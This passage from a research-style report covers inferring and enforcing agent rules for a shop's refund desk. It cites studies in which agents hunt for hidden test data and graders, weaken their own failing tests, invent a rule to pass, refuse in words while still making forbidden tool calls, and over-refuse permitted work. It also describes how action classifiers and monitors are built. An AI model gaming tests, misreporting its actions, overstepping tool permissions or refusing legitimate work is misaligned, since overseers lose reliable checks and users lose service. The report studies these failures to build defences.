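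| Business | Facts in the policy | Tasks | Passed by the best developer's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 85 | 6 | 55.9% |
| Retailer | 119 | 6 | 72.8% |
| Telecoms company | 155 | 6 | 48.2% |
| Bank | 2,969 | 35 | 5.9% |

The bank has 35 of the 53 tasks, so its results largely determine the average. If each business counted equally, the best developer would score about 46%. A small shop's policy is probably closer in size to the retailer's than to the bank's.

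In the tasks that included all of the bank's records, developers opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. They ran between 22 and 53 keyword searches and built the agent from the results. Keyword search is a poor way to find unwritten rules because it finds a rule only if the developer guesses a word that appears near it. For example, a search for "policy" or "prohibited" won't find an operator's remark that "we can't do that for gift cards".

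In some tasks, 20 to 25 of the requirements were missing from the records, and the developer could learn them only by asking a simulated client. Builds scored 0.16 on average when the developer asked no questions and 0.50 when it asked four or more. The developers chose how much to ask, so other differences between the builds may explain part of this gap. But some of the missed answers were easy to get. One developer searched three times for a missing memo about a minimum amount and then delivered its agent without the figure, which the client would have given if asked. A team that extracts rules from transcripts should therefore have the model list what it couldn't find and put those questions to the operators.

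These scores don't isolate the extraction of rules, because several other things lowered them:

- Some tasks had faulty interfaces to the business's systems. Every developer noticed when a booking went through but reported a timeout. No developer noticed that search results continued on a further page.
- Each task limited the average cost of a conversation. Twenty-one builds exceeded the limit, and the penalty wiped out an otherwise positive score for ten of them.
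- The agent's design mattered. In one telecoms experiment, a one-line hint about how to structure the agent raised the score from 31% to 67% without adding any information about the policy.

A researcher could test extraction alone by comparing the extracted rules with the hidden facts and counting how many the method recovered, missed and invented. Prohibitions need a separate count, because a method that recovers 95% of a policy may still miss the few rules that prevent serious harm.

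The policy also has to stay hidden. Depending on the developer, between 17% and 42% of runs included an attempt to find the test data or the grading program. None succeeded, because the researchers had kept the answers out of the environment. A model may also know a public policy from its training data, so Shi and colleagues changed the names and values in the airline and retail policies. Similarly, "Refunds to a gift card above £37 need a supervisor" would be a better hidden rule than "verify first", which a model could guess without reading any transcripts.

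Whoever extracts the rules shouldn't also write the tests. In six builds, the developer weakened its own failing tests instead of fixing the agent. Another developer couldn't find a presentation that the records mentioned, so it made up the rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until the test passed.

Even an independent answer key can contain errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of policy-based tests, lists identical inputs with conflicting answers marked correct, and cases where the policy allows a choice but the scoring accepts only one answer. Shi and colleagues made sure that every fact was either in the records or known to the client. In a real business, some facts may be in neither place, so a method will probably recover less from a real log than from a benchmark of similar size.

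### Planting violations

The shop can also create breaches by editing acceptable cases. In Dana's chat, she looked up order 5512, verified the customer and refunded £40. Small changes to this trace test different parts of the rule:

| Change to Dana's case | Right decision on the payment | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the identity check | Block | Whether the rule requires a check |
| Move the check to after the refund | Block | The order of events |
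| Change the result of the check to "failed" | Block | The result, not just the call |
| Verify a customer who didn't place the order | Block | The link between customer and order |
| Delete the check and replace the refund with a £40 voucher | Block | Other ways to pay the customer |
| Add a failed check before the successful one | Allow | A harmless case that resembles a breach |
| Look the order up again after the check | Allow | A harmless change of order |

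The last two rows are necessary because a rule that blocked every payment would catch all the planted breaches. The rest of the trace must also fit the change. If the shop deletes the identity check but the customer still gives a postcode, a language model might flag the case because the conversation makes no sense.

Planted violations can test human reviewers too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in an environment built for the study. Once per session, an approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. A classifier, a language model that checks the agent's actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more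 requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

A shop that learns rules from its supervisor's approvals could run the same experiment by planting breaches among its refund requests. Under the earlier model of habitual approval, a supervisor who catches 13.6% of the planted breaches approves about 86% of requests without reading them, so their approvals are almost useless as labels.

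Planted violations can be easier to catch than real ones. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The two sets contain different kinds of action, and with only 52 real examples, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. Still, the difference is plausible, because a real overstep usually looks like ordinary work by an agent trying to help. The shop should therefore add every real breach to its tests, however few there are.

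After repairing a rule, the shop needs new planted violations, because the old ones have become training data. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of synthetic attacks to learn from and withheld another. Among the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

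### Counting false alarms at realistic rates

Tests with planted violations contain a much larger share of breaches than real work does. Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are prohibited. A rule catches 98% of the prohibited calls and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones. The numbers of catches and false alarms are

$$0.98\times 10=9.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\times 9{,}990\approx 500 ,$$

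so the precision is

$$\frac{9.8}{9.8+500}\approx 0.019 .$$

In real work, about one in every 52 flagged calls will be a breach. On a test with 100 prohibited and 100 acceptable calls, the same rule would flag 98 prohibited calls and 5 acceptable ones, a precision of 95%. The rule's error rates are the same in both cases, but precision differs because prohibited calls make up half of the test and only a thousandth of the real work.

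Anthropic measured the error rates of a working two-stage classifier. A fast filter answers yes or no, erring towards blocking, and the model then reasons about the flagged calls. The researchers measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and misses on the 52 real oversteps. The table applies these rates to the example of 10 prohibited calls in 10,000.

| Check | Acceptable calls flagged | Prohibited calls caught | False alarms | Catches | Precision |
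|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule above | 5% | 98% | 500 | 9.8 | 2% |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 93.4% | 849 | 9.3 | 1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 83% | 40 | 8.3 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms but misses one more breach. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed breach does. It probably is for a £40 refund, but it may not be for the deletion of a customer's purchase history.

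If about one call in 1,000 is a breach, a rule that catches 98% of breaches can flag no more than about 0.1% of acceptable calls for half of its flags to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is this low requires testing the rule on about 3,000 acceptable calls without a single false alarm. A test on a hundred acceptable traces can't distinguish such a rule from one that would send the supervisor far too many false alarms.

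The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. If a supervisor spends two minutes on each flagged call, the 510 calls in the first row take 17 hours. Claude Code instead returns the blocked call to the agent with a reason, so the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. At the refund desk, a message such as "verify the customer first" would turn many false alarms into unnecessary identity checks, each of which takes the customer a minute.

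Before enforcing the rule, the shop can run it silently for a few weeks and record which calls it would have blocked. This gives a false-alarm rate for the shop's own customers and tools, but a less reliable estimate of missed violations, because someone has to search for them among the calls the rule let through.

### The same principles, different decisions

All of these tests measure a rule together with the model that applies it and the method for combining it with other rules. Changing either can produce different decisions from the same written rules. Research on people's preferences between answers shows this clearly.

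Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with pairs of answers to the same request and a record of which answer someone preferred. They look for a short list of written principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. The name refers to Constitutional AI, which goes the other way and uses written principles to produce feedback for training a model. The inverse method has five steps:

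1. A language model sees one pair and the person's choice, and suggests principles that could explain it, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. Software groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. The principle can vote for either answer or be irrelevant.
5. The method discards principles that were relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or didn't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by their correct votes minus their incorrect votes, and keeps the best few.

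A language model then receives the final list and predicts the choices in new pairs.

The researchers ran a hidden-policy test with 30 pairs generated from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats over dogs. The recovered principles often closely matched the hidden rules. In a harder test, they reversed people's real choices so that a model's normal judgement would usually be wrong. With principles learned from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the choices in 65 new reversed pairs, compared with 27% without the principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

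The fifth step is unsuitable for rare prohibitions. If a rule about deleting purchase histories is relevant to one pair in a thousand, the method discards the rule even if it is always right. The threshold can be lowered, but this also lets in principles that fit a few pairs by coincidence.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, kept the principles fixed and varied how they were combined. In one version, a language-model judge read the whole list before choosing an answer. In another, each principle voted and the majority won. Across three datasets and six choices of model, the two versions picked the same answer 73.4% of the time. On new pairs, the judge matched people's choices 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%. If their errors were unrelated, methods with these accuracies would agree about 53% of the time, so the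 observed agreement is well above chance. But more than a quarter of the decisions depended on something other than the written principles.

Individual principles were also ambiguous. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which one it favoured only 72% of the time. A single model made the same choice 80.5% of the time when it repeated the task. Clifford and colleagues then filtered out weak principles and rewrote mediocre ones, using examples of where each had succeeded and failed. This raised the judge's agreement with the majority vote to 78.4%, so better wording solves part of the problem.

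The method of combining rules matters when one of them is a constraint. Suppose the shop's list tells the agent to prefer the faster reply, the friendlier reply, and the reply that verifies the customer before paying a refund. One reply cheerfully issues the refund at once, and another asks for a postcode first. A majority vote chooses the unverified refund by two to one, and a judge may choose either reply, depending on how much weight it gives to verification. Preferences shouldn't be able to override a constraint, so the system should first remove the replies that violate it and then use the preferences to choose among the rest.

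The refund rule should cause less disagreement than these principles did, because people's preferences between chat answers are partly a matter of taste. Applying the rule still requires judgement, for example when deciding whether a check has confirmed who placed the order if the postcode matches but the email address has a typing error. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its classifier. In most of the missed actions the researchers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that something the user said earlier gave permission. A shop can find such gaps by having two models apply the rule to the same cases several times, and asking a manager about the cases where the decisions differ.

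### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

The shop can put its rule in the agent's prompt or have a program check each tool call before it runs. The logistics carrier's rules scored higher as code than in a prompt, but its developers had also improved the code while it was in use. Studies of robots and of long conversations offer closer comparisons.

In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to control a robot arm. Each task included an obstacle, such as a wine bottle, and the prompt told the model not to touch it. GPT-6 Astra with a library of stored skills avoided the obstacle in only 34.4% of 320 simulated runs. The model mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning and then often planned a route through it.

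The researchers then added a check outside the model. A program rejects any proposed route that comes too close to the obstacle's measured position, and the model has to plan another. A related procedure chooses a safe direction for gripping or releasing an object. With both, the robot avoided the obstacle 91.9% of the time and completed 81.2% of the tasks, up from 50.0%.

The check was still needed with a stronger model. With the same skills and only the prompt, the older GPT-5.5 avoided the obstacle 43.8% of the time, more often than GPT-6 Astra. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents fail to avoid the obstacle partly because they reuse stored skills from obstacle-free scenes without adapting them. They also note that the instruction appears near the beginning of a conversation that grows to tens of thousands of tokens.

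Only part of the improvement comes from enforcement. The added system also measures where things are and helps the model plan, which would be useful even without a ban. Its advantage over AEGIS, an earlier and simpler filter, suggests that this help matters. AEGIS corrects a robot's individual movements but can't propose a new route. With it, the robot avoided the obstacle 68.9% of the time, but completed only 46.3% of tasks with two goals, compared with 54.3% without the filter. A check at the refund desk should likewise report which step is missing, so that the agent can finish the case.

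Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested whether agents still follow a rule that the user stated much earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but get approval before deleting anything. After many unrelated and harmless exchanges, the user asks it to continue the clean-up without repeating the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without approval. The benchmark has 103 such scenarios, involving files, email, finance and other work. Each scenario has versions with a short or long history, and with or without a reminder of the rule when the task resumes.

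With a long history, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs when the user repeated the rule and in 12.4% when the user did not. With a short history, the rate was 1.0% either way, so it rose only when the conversation was long and the user gave no reminder. In 11.5% of matched pairs of runs, the model completed the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, which a busy support chat could easily reach.

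Their defence, STAR-Guard, has two parts. When a user states a rule, a language model stores it together with the kind of task and action to which it applies. If a related task comes up later, the system adds the rule to the current request. A program then checks each proposed action against the stored rule before it runs, and either carries out the missing step or blocks the action. The researchers tested the parts separately on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with long histories and no reminder from the user:

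| Defence | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| The specific rule, added to the request | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Check before each action | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Added rule and check | 81.2% | 1.9% |

Most of the benefit came from having the right rule at the right moment, whether in the prompt or in code. Checking the rule in code left about half as many violations as adding it to the prompt. The check couldn't remove them all, because a language model still has to extract the rule correctly and recognise when it applies.

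With GPT-5.5, the full system had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. These were five repetitions of 103 scenarios, so if the repetitions tend to turn out alike, the true rate could still be almost 3%. Small rates matter for an agent that works all day. Shen and colleagues show that if every opportunity carries a risk of at least $\varepsilon$, whatever happened before, the probability of at least one violation in $n$ opportunities is at least

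$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

With a risk of 1%, this reaches 63% after 100 opportunities.

A model may also understand a rule but not follow it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's model often carried out a cyberattack in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

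The refund desk should therefore put its rule in both the prompt and a program in front of the payment system. The prompt helps the agent plan for the identity check, and the program stops any refund without one, however well the model has learned restraint in training. The program should read the result of the check from the desk's own software, because the agent could misreport it. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier ignores the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk it into allowing an action. The classifier also ignores tool results, which could contain planted instructions, but the desk's program can't do the same because it needs the result of the identity check, which is a tool result.

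The program also has to cover every way of paying a customer. In the robot study, checking the route but not the grip left GPT-6 Astra's avoidance rate at 80.0%. Likewise, a check on refunds alone would miss vouchers. Code can't easily enforce the part of the rule about what the agent says, such as a ban on promising a refund before verification. The shop needs a second language model to check each message before the agent sends it, and must also measure that model's false alarms and misses.

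## Inferred constraints compared with refusal training and written specifications

The shop may need to infer the refund rule from its records, even though this takes opportunity counts, labels and tests. The model behind its agent already refuses many harmful requests, but its refusal training happened before it reached the shop and may not cover the shop's own rules. A manager could add "verify first" to the agent's instructions in a minute, but only if someone has noticed the rule.

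### What refusal training leaves behind

Refusal training starts with requests that a developer wants its model to decline, such as a request for a phishing email. In the simplest version, people or another model write a refusal $y$ for each request $x$. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make these refusals more probable:

$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

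In a second stage, the model usually generates several answers to each request, and training raises the probability of the answers that people or a scoring model rate higher. Developers also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

This training makes small changes to billions of parameters. It leaves a disposition to refuse certain requests, but no list of prohibitions that a manager could read. The closest thing to an inspectable trace is a "refusal direction" in the model's activations. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, computed it for five open models by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at one layer:

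$$\hat r=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}.$$

When a model's activations had a small component in this direction, the model was more likely to make an unsafe tool call. But removing the component made three of the five models refuse less and the other two refuse more, so the direction is at best useful for predicting unsafe calls.

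The disposition depends mainly on what the user asks the model to do. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a web address and a harmful request, and recorded whether they fetched the page. They split 147 of the requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (explaining how to produce it) and a modifier ("step by step"), then replaced or removed one or more parts at a time. Making the operation harmless changed how often the models fetched the page by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic.

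When a customer asks a refund agent to "please refund my kettle", both the topic and the operation are harmless. The agent breaks the constraint by skipping a required step, so the request itself contains nothing that refusal training would teach the agent to refuse.

### From chat to tool calls

Refusal training doesn't fully carry over to tool calls, even when the request is plainly harmful. Gupta and colleagues wrote matching versions of each request, one for chat and others for an agent with tools for finance, healthcare, education or legal work. A program checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as submitting a form without the required approval ticket.

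Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made an unsafe call for 52% of the requests it had refused. The rate was 23% for Llama-3.1-70B and 10% for Command R 7B, the lowest of the five models. Command R's low rate is less reassuring because it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those runs was unsafe.

The tool versions also named specific tools, so their wording may explain part of the difference. However, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. According to the study, the models still detect the harm but refuse at a different threshold.

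A model can also refuse in writing and act anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it requested the forbidden clinical records. Even when the system prompt told the models to check authorisation first, they refused in writing and acted anyway 219 times, in roughly 5% of the runs designed to provoke a violation. Nawal and colleagues found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful tool calls in their test. Anyone who reads only the agent's messages would count these cases as refusals.

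Refusal training on plain text does transfer to tool calls to some extent. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. In three combinations of model and training method, the models then made fewer harmful calls and still used the tool for harmless requests. Some harmful calls remained, and the researchers ran each training method only once.

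### Harm that appears partway through a task

An agent usually can't tell from a customer's first message whether a refund is allowed. It may find out only when it opens the order and sees someone else's name. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, covers a related danger, in which each step looks plausible but the steps together cause harm.

In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) separated how risky a task looks from whether it is permitted. They built groups of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. For example, deleting a shop customer's records looks risky, but there may be a valid approval on file. The table shows results on 1,000 such groups for five of the 17 systems they tested.

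| Model | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The first three models almost never took the forbidden action, so the safety training of strong models does extend to harm that emerges during a task. But they also failed to complete many permitted tasks, and the two Qwen rows suggest that caution was the main reason. The "uncensored" version, a label that usually means someone has modified the model to refuse less, completed 90.2% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, so a lack of skill explains few of the original model's failures. Caution also prevented many forbidden actions, since safety was 31 points lower in the uncensored version.

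Yang, Mi and colleagues added a small model that revises the agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has found so far. Across ten systems, this raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 points and safety on forbidden tasks by 5.4 points.

The researchers created the forbidden tasks in this test by disguising openly harmful ones. A model that knows about harm in general can recognise them once it sees the evidence. A local rule is harder to recognise because breaking it may harm nobody in a particular case, as when an agent refunds an honest customer without checking.

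A closer comparison comes from Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They gave agents legitimate tasks and six tools, each sufficient for the task. Three of the tools had more access than necessary, so the agent could go wrong only in how it did the work. The researchers then applied AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful multi-step requests:

| Model | Score for carrying out harmful tasks, before → after | Unnecessary use of powerful tools, before → after |
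|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4 → 10.5 | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 → 6.7 | 50.4% → 60.7% |

The training taught the models to refuse harmful requests very well but barely improved their restraint in ordinary work. Both models are small, and some larger ones, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, used the powerful tools in fewer than 10% of cases. Agents can evidently learn such restraint, but training them to refuse harmful requests isn't a reliable way to teach it.

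### Developers' behaviour documents

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains one of them, the Model Spec, which gives every instruction a level of authority. Neither businesses nor users can override OpenAI's hard rules. Instructions from the business that deploys the model outrank those from its users. Defaults, such as the model's tone, apply until someone asks for something else.

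For actions with side effects, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists considerations instead of fixed rules, including preferring reversible steps, keeping actions in proportion to the goal and avoiding bad surprises. A model that follows this guidance might hesitate before a large refund, but nothing in it requires an identity check, and another aim of the document is to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. The Model Spec helps the refund desk mainly when instructions conflict. If the shop requires a check and a customer asks to skip it, the model should follow the shop's instruction, but the shop still has to supply that instruction.

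Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. The 2023 version was a list of guidelines that Claude had trouble applying to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The January 2026 version relies more on principles and reasoning, and keeps a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

Developers use written specifications in training, so these specifications overlap with refusal training. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude critiques and revises its own answers against the constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) adds that Anthropic uses the document to produce training examples and rank answers.

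OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to have a model reason explicitly about a written policy. It had three steps:

1. A model received a request together with the relevant safety policy, reasoned about how the policy applied, and answered.
2. The researchers kept the best examples, removed the policy from the prompt and trained a model on the rest. The model therefore had to learn to recall the policy by itself.
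3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that a judge with access to the policy rated highly.

A trained model works from what it has learned of the policy, which may differ from the text people can read. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It describes deliberative alignment as helpful but incomplete. Training also can't cover every unusual case, and it can lag behind changes to the policy.

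### A business's policy text

The shop's own policy is the second level of written specification. Most businesses put this text in the agent's prompt, where it is easy to add and change, but the agent can still break the policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail policy under which refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its prompt but tried to make the payment anyway.

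The rule also has to get from the company's documents into the agent's instructions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) used language models to extract rules from a company's design documents and code for two applications, one in human resources and one in computer security. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules that engineers had identified for the human resources application and 19% of those for the security application. Current models would probably find more, but a business with plenty of documents can still fail to extract all the rules from them, as can one with plenty of transcripts.

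### Executable rules

At the third level, people write rules in a language that software can enforce. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced the language in which experts wrote AutoSpec's starting rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In this format, the refund rule could be:

```
rule @verify_before_refund
trigger issue_refund
check !customer_verified
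enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Instead of stopping, the rule could refer the decision to a person, have the model reconsider, or run another action, such as the missing identity check. A programmer has to write the test `customer_verified`, which must check the case history.

Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, has order built into its language. One of their examples requires an agent to identify a customer before opening an order. Adapted to the refund desk, with an identity check that returns the customer's account number, it becomes:

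```
before(
  issue_refund(order=order, amount=.*), True,
  f:verify_identity(customer=.*),
  output(f) != "failed" &&
  state(order_belongs_to(order)) == output(f)
)
```

A refund requires an earlier successful identity check that matched the order's owner. Whenever the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the case and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether such formulas can all be true together, then checks for a violation. If it finds one, Agent-C has the model generate a different call. With open models, Agent-C can go back and change only the part of the call that caused the violation.

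In simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline, Agent-C raised compliance with the tool policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, as it should when software blocks every breach of the specification. The more informative result is that the agents also completed more tasks within the policy, rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

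The guarantee covers only what the specification contains, so the rule above would still allow a voucher for an unverified customer. Blocking a call also doesn't train the model to stop attempting it. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls just as often when software blocked them as when it didn't.

### The approaches side by side

| | Refusal training | Written specification | Inferred constraint |
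|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Requests with refusals or ratings | Rules that people can state | Traces, corrections and labels |
| Coverage | Requests that resemble known harms | Anything someone thinks to include, even if it has never happened | Rules that have left evidence in the records |
| Who authorised it | The model's developer | The owner of the document | Nobody, until someone approves it |
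| Inspection | Test the model | Read the text or code | Read the rule and its evidence, if the method produces a readable rule |
| Revision | Retrain the model | Edit the document | Collect more evidence, or edit the rule |
| Typical failure | Blocks permitted work that looks risky | Omits a rule, or the agent ignores the text | Turns a habit into a rule, or misses a rule that people often break |
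| "Verify first" | Not learned, because a refund request looks harmless | Enforceable once someone writes it | Recoverable if operators could have skipped the check |

A business can't rely on one method for everything. A shop has no logs or expertise relevant to biological weapons, so the developer's refusal training is the best protection available. That training doesn't help with the £50 limit on refunds that Dana can approve alone.

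### Requirements that nobody states

A capable agent might work out unwritten rules from the situation, without any logs. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 simulated iPhone tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. A reasonable person would expect it to spare active projects and files without a backup, and the agent can find out which files those are by checking.

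The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. On the 56 tasks with a risk of irreversible harm, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 50.0%. Agents often acted on what they saw first without looking for more information.

These figures understate how well agents handle ordinary requests. The researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and another passed. They also didn't let agents ask questions, although asking "Do you have a backup?" would have solved some of the problems. Newer models may also do better.

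However, more capable models won't close the gap for every kind of rule. The requirements in this test came from common sense, and the evidence was available on the phone. But a shop's £50 limit could just as well be £30 or £80, and an agent can't work out which from the order or the customer's message. It can learn the limit only from a person, a document or past cases. The strongest reason to infer constraints from behaviour is that many local rules are arbitrary and may appear only in the record of what operators did.

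*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that checks agents' traces for broken rules. AgentPex has a language model extract the rules stated in the agent's prompt and tool descriptions. The model must not infer or assume any others, and it returns an empty list for any kind of rule that is not stated explicitly.

Checking a trace against stated rules alone can reveal violations that a benchmark score misses. In one trace, an airline's agent cancelled two duplicate bookings and got a perfect score from the benchmark, which checks the final records. AgentPex found four messages in which the agent both wrote to the customer and called a tool, which its prompt prohibited. If a refund desk's prompt said "verify first", the same method could detect a refund made before the check.

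AgentPex still relies partly on inference. It also marked the airline's agent down for not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them. That requirement came from a plan that a language model had written for the task. Rechecking is sensible, but the example shows how easily an unstated expectation can become a standard for judging an agent.

Inferring constraints from logs has two weaknesses that justify insisting on stated rules. Rare catastrophes leave almost no evidence in ordinary logs, as the earlier calculations showed, so someone has to state the rules against them. Logs also record what people do, which may not be what they should do. If operators on every team ask customers with foreign-sounding names for a second proof of identity, an inference method could report this as a constraint, and an agent would then apply it to every such customer.

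In a related argument about models in general, OpenAI says that intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make, and that people need a public text to debate the rules and to tell a fault from intended behaviour. This is an argument against leaving a model to derive its conduct from a goal such as "be helpful and safe", but it doesn't rule out using past behaviour to find rules that people then write down.

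The disagreement therefore depends largely on how inferred rules are used. AgentPex's caution makes sense if software enforces them immediately, because an invented rule would then block customers. If a manager is asked to confirm each rule first, an invented one wastes a few minutes. Ignoring unstated rules could do the shop much more harm, because its agent would pay unverified customers until someone noticed.

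### Training on limits set in advance

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use no more authority than a task requires. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and making lasting changes. For a whole run $\tau$, they took the highest score of each kind, $\mathbf z_\tau$. People had set a sufficient level $\mathbf z_{\text{req}}(x)$ for each task $x$ in advance, and the excess is

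$$\Delta(\tau,x)=\max\big(\mathbf z_\tau-\mathbf z_{\text{req}}(x),\,\mathbf 0\big),$$

calculated separately for each kind. Training rewarded the model for finishing the task with adequate evidence and penalised the excess.

A run counted as a "safe success" if the agent completed the task, gathered the required evidence, left the system in the right state and didn't exceed its authority. On 500 held-out tasks, the safe-success rate rose from 64.4% before training to 98.5% after. About 30 of the 34 points came from greater competence, since the reported counts imply that the completion rate rose from about 69% to 99%. Restraint also improved, with the share of completed runs in which the agent exceeded its authority falling from 6.6% to 0.8%.

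The headline figure also comes from the best of three training runs. On a subset of the same tasks, the three runs scored 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3%.

The training transferred poorly to a different test. On the tool-choice tasks of Yang, Bu and colleagues, the model used unnecessarily powerful tools 45.2% of the time before training and 45.0% after. With a written instruction to prefer less powerful tools, the rates were 41.2% and 37.9%. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them in the style of that test, which reduced the rate to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it. The model's restraint was mostly limited to tasks similar to those in the training data, and a written instruction still helped. Tu and Tu conclude that such training complements permission checks but doesn't replace them.

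This experiment doesn't show that inferred limits would work equally well, because the researchers knew the right limits from the start. If a shop derived $\mathbf z_{\text{req}}$ from its logs, training would reproduce any mistakes in that estimate. An upper limit on authority also isn't enough to enforce "verify first", because a refund requires the power to pay whether or not the agent has checked the customer's identity. The shop would have to make the identity check part of the required evidence.

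### Who authorises an inferred rule

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. An inferred rule has not been proposed and approved in this way. The operators whose behaviour suggested it were doing their jobs, not setting policy, and the model that put it into words has no authority to set policy.

Operators can still confirm that a rule exists in practice, but the person who answers for the consequences should decide whether the shop wants it. That might be the head of customer service for "verify first", but a rule about customers' names should go to someone who knows discrimination law.

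Before anyone approves the inferred rules, the shop can treat restrictions and permissions differently. If an inferred rule says a refund needs a check, the agent can pause and ask a person, since a mistake causes only a delay. The agent should ignore an inferred rule that exempts customers with a long history from checks until someone approves it, because a mistake costs money. Some restrictions, such as the demand for extra proof from customers with foreign-sounding names, also do harm if the agent applies them before approval, so a person should read every inferred rule before it affects anyone.

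AgentSpec lets a language model draft rules for a user to review. In Kholkar and Ahuja's tests, security engineers could approve a draft policy, reject it or request changes, and they requested changes to both drafts before using them. Kholkar and Ahuja plan to extract candidate rules from logs of agents at work, which would connect human review to methods for learning from traces.

After approval, the rule joins the shop's specification. The entry for "verify first" might look like this:

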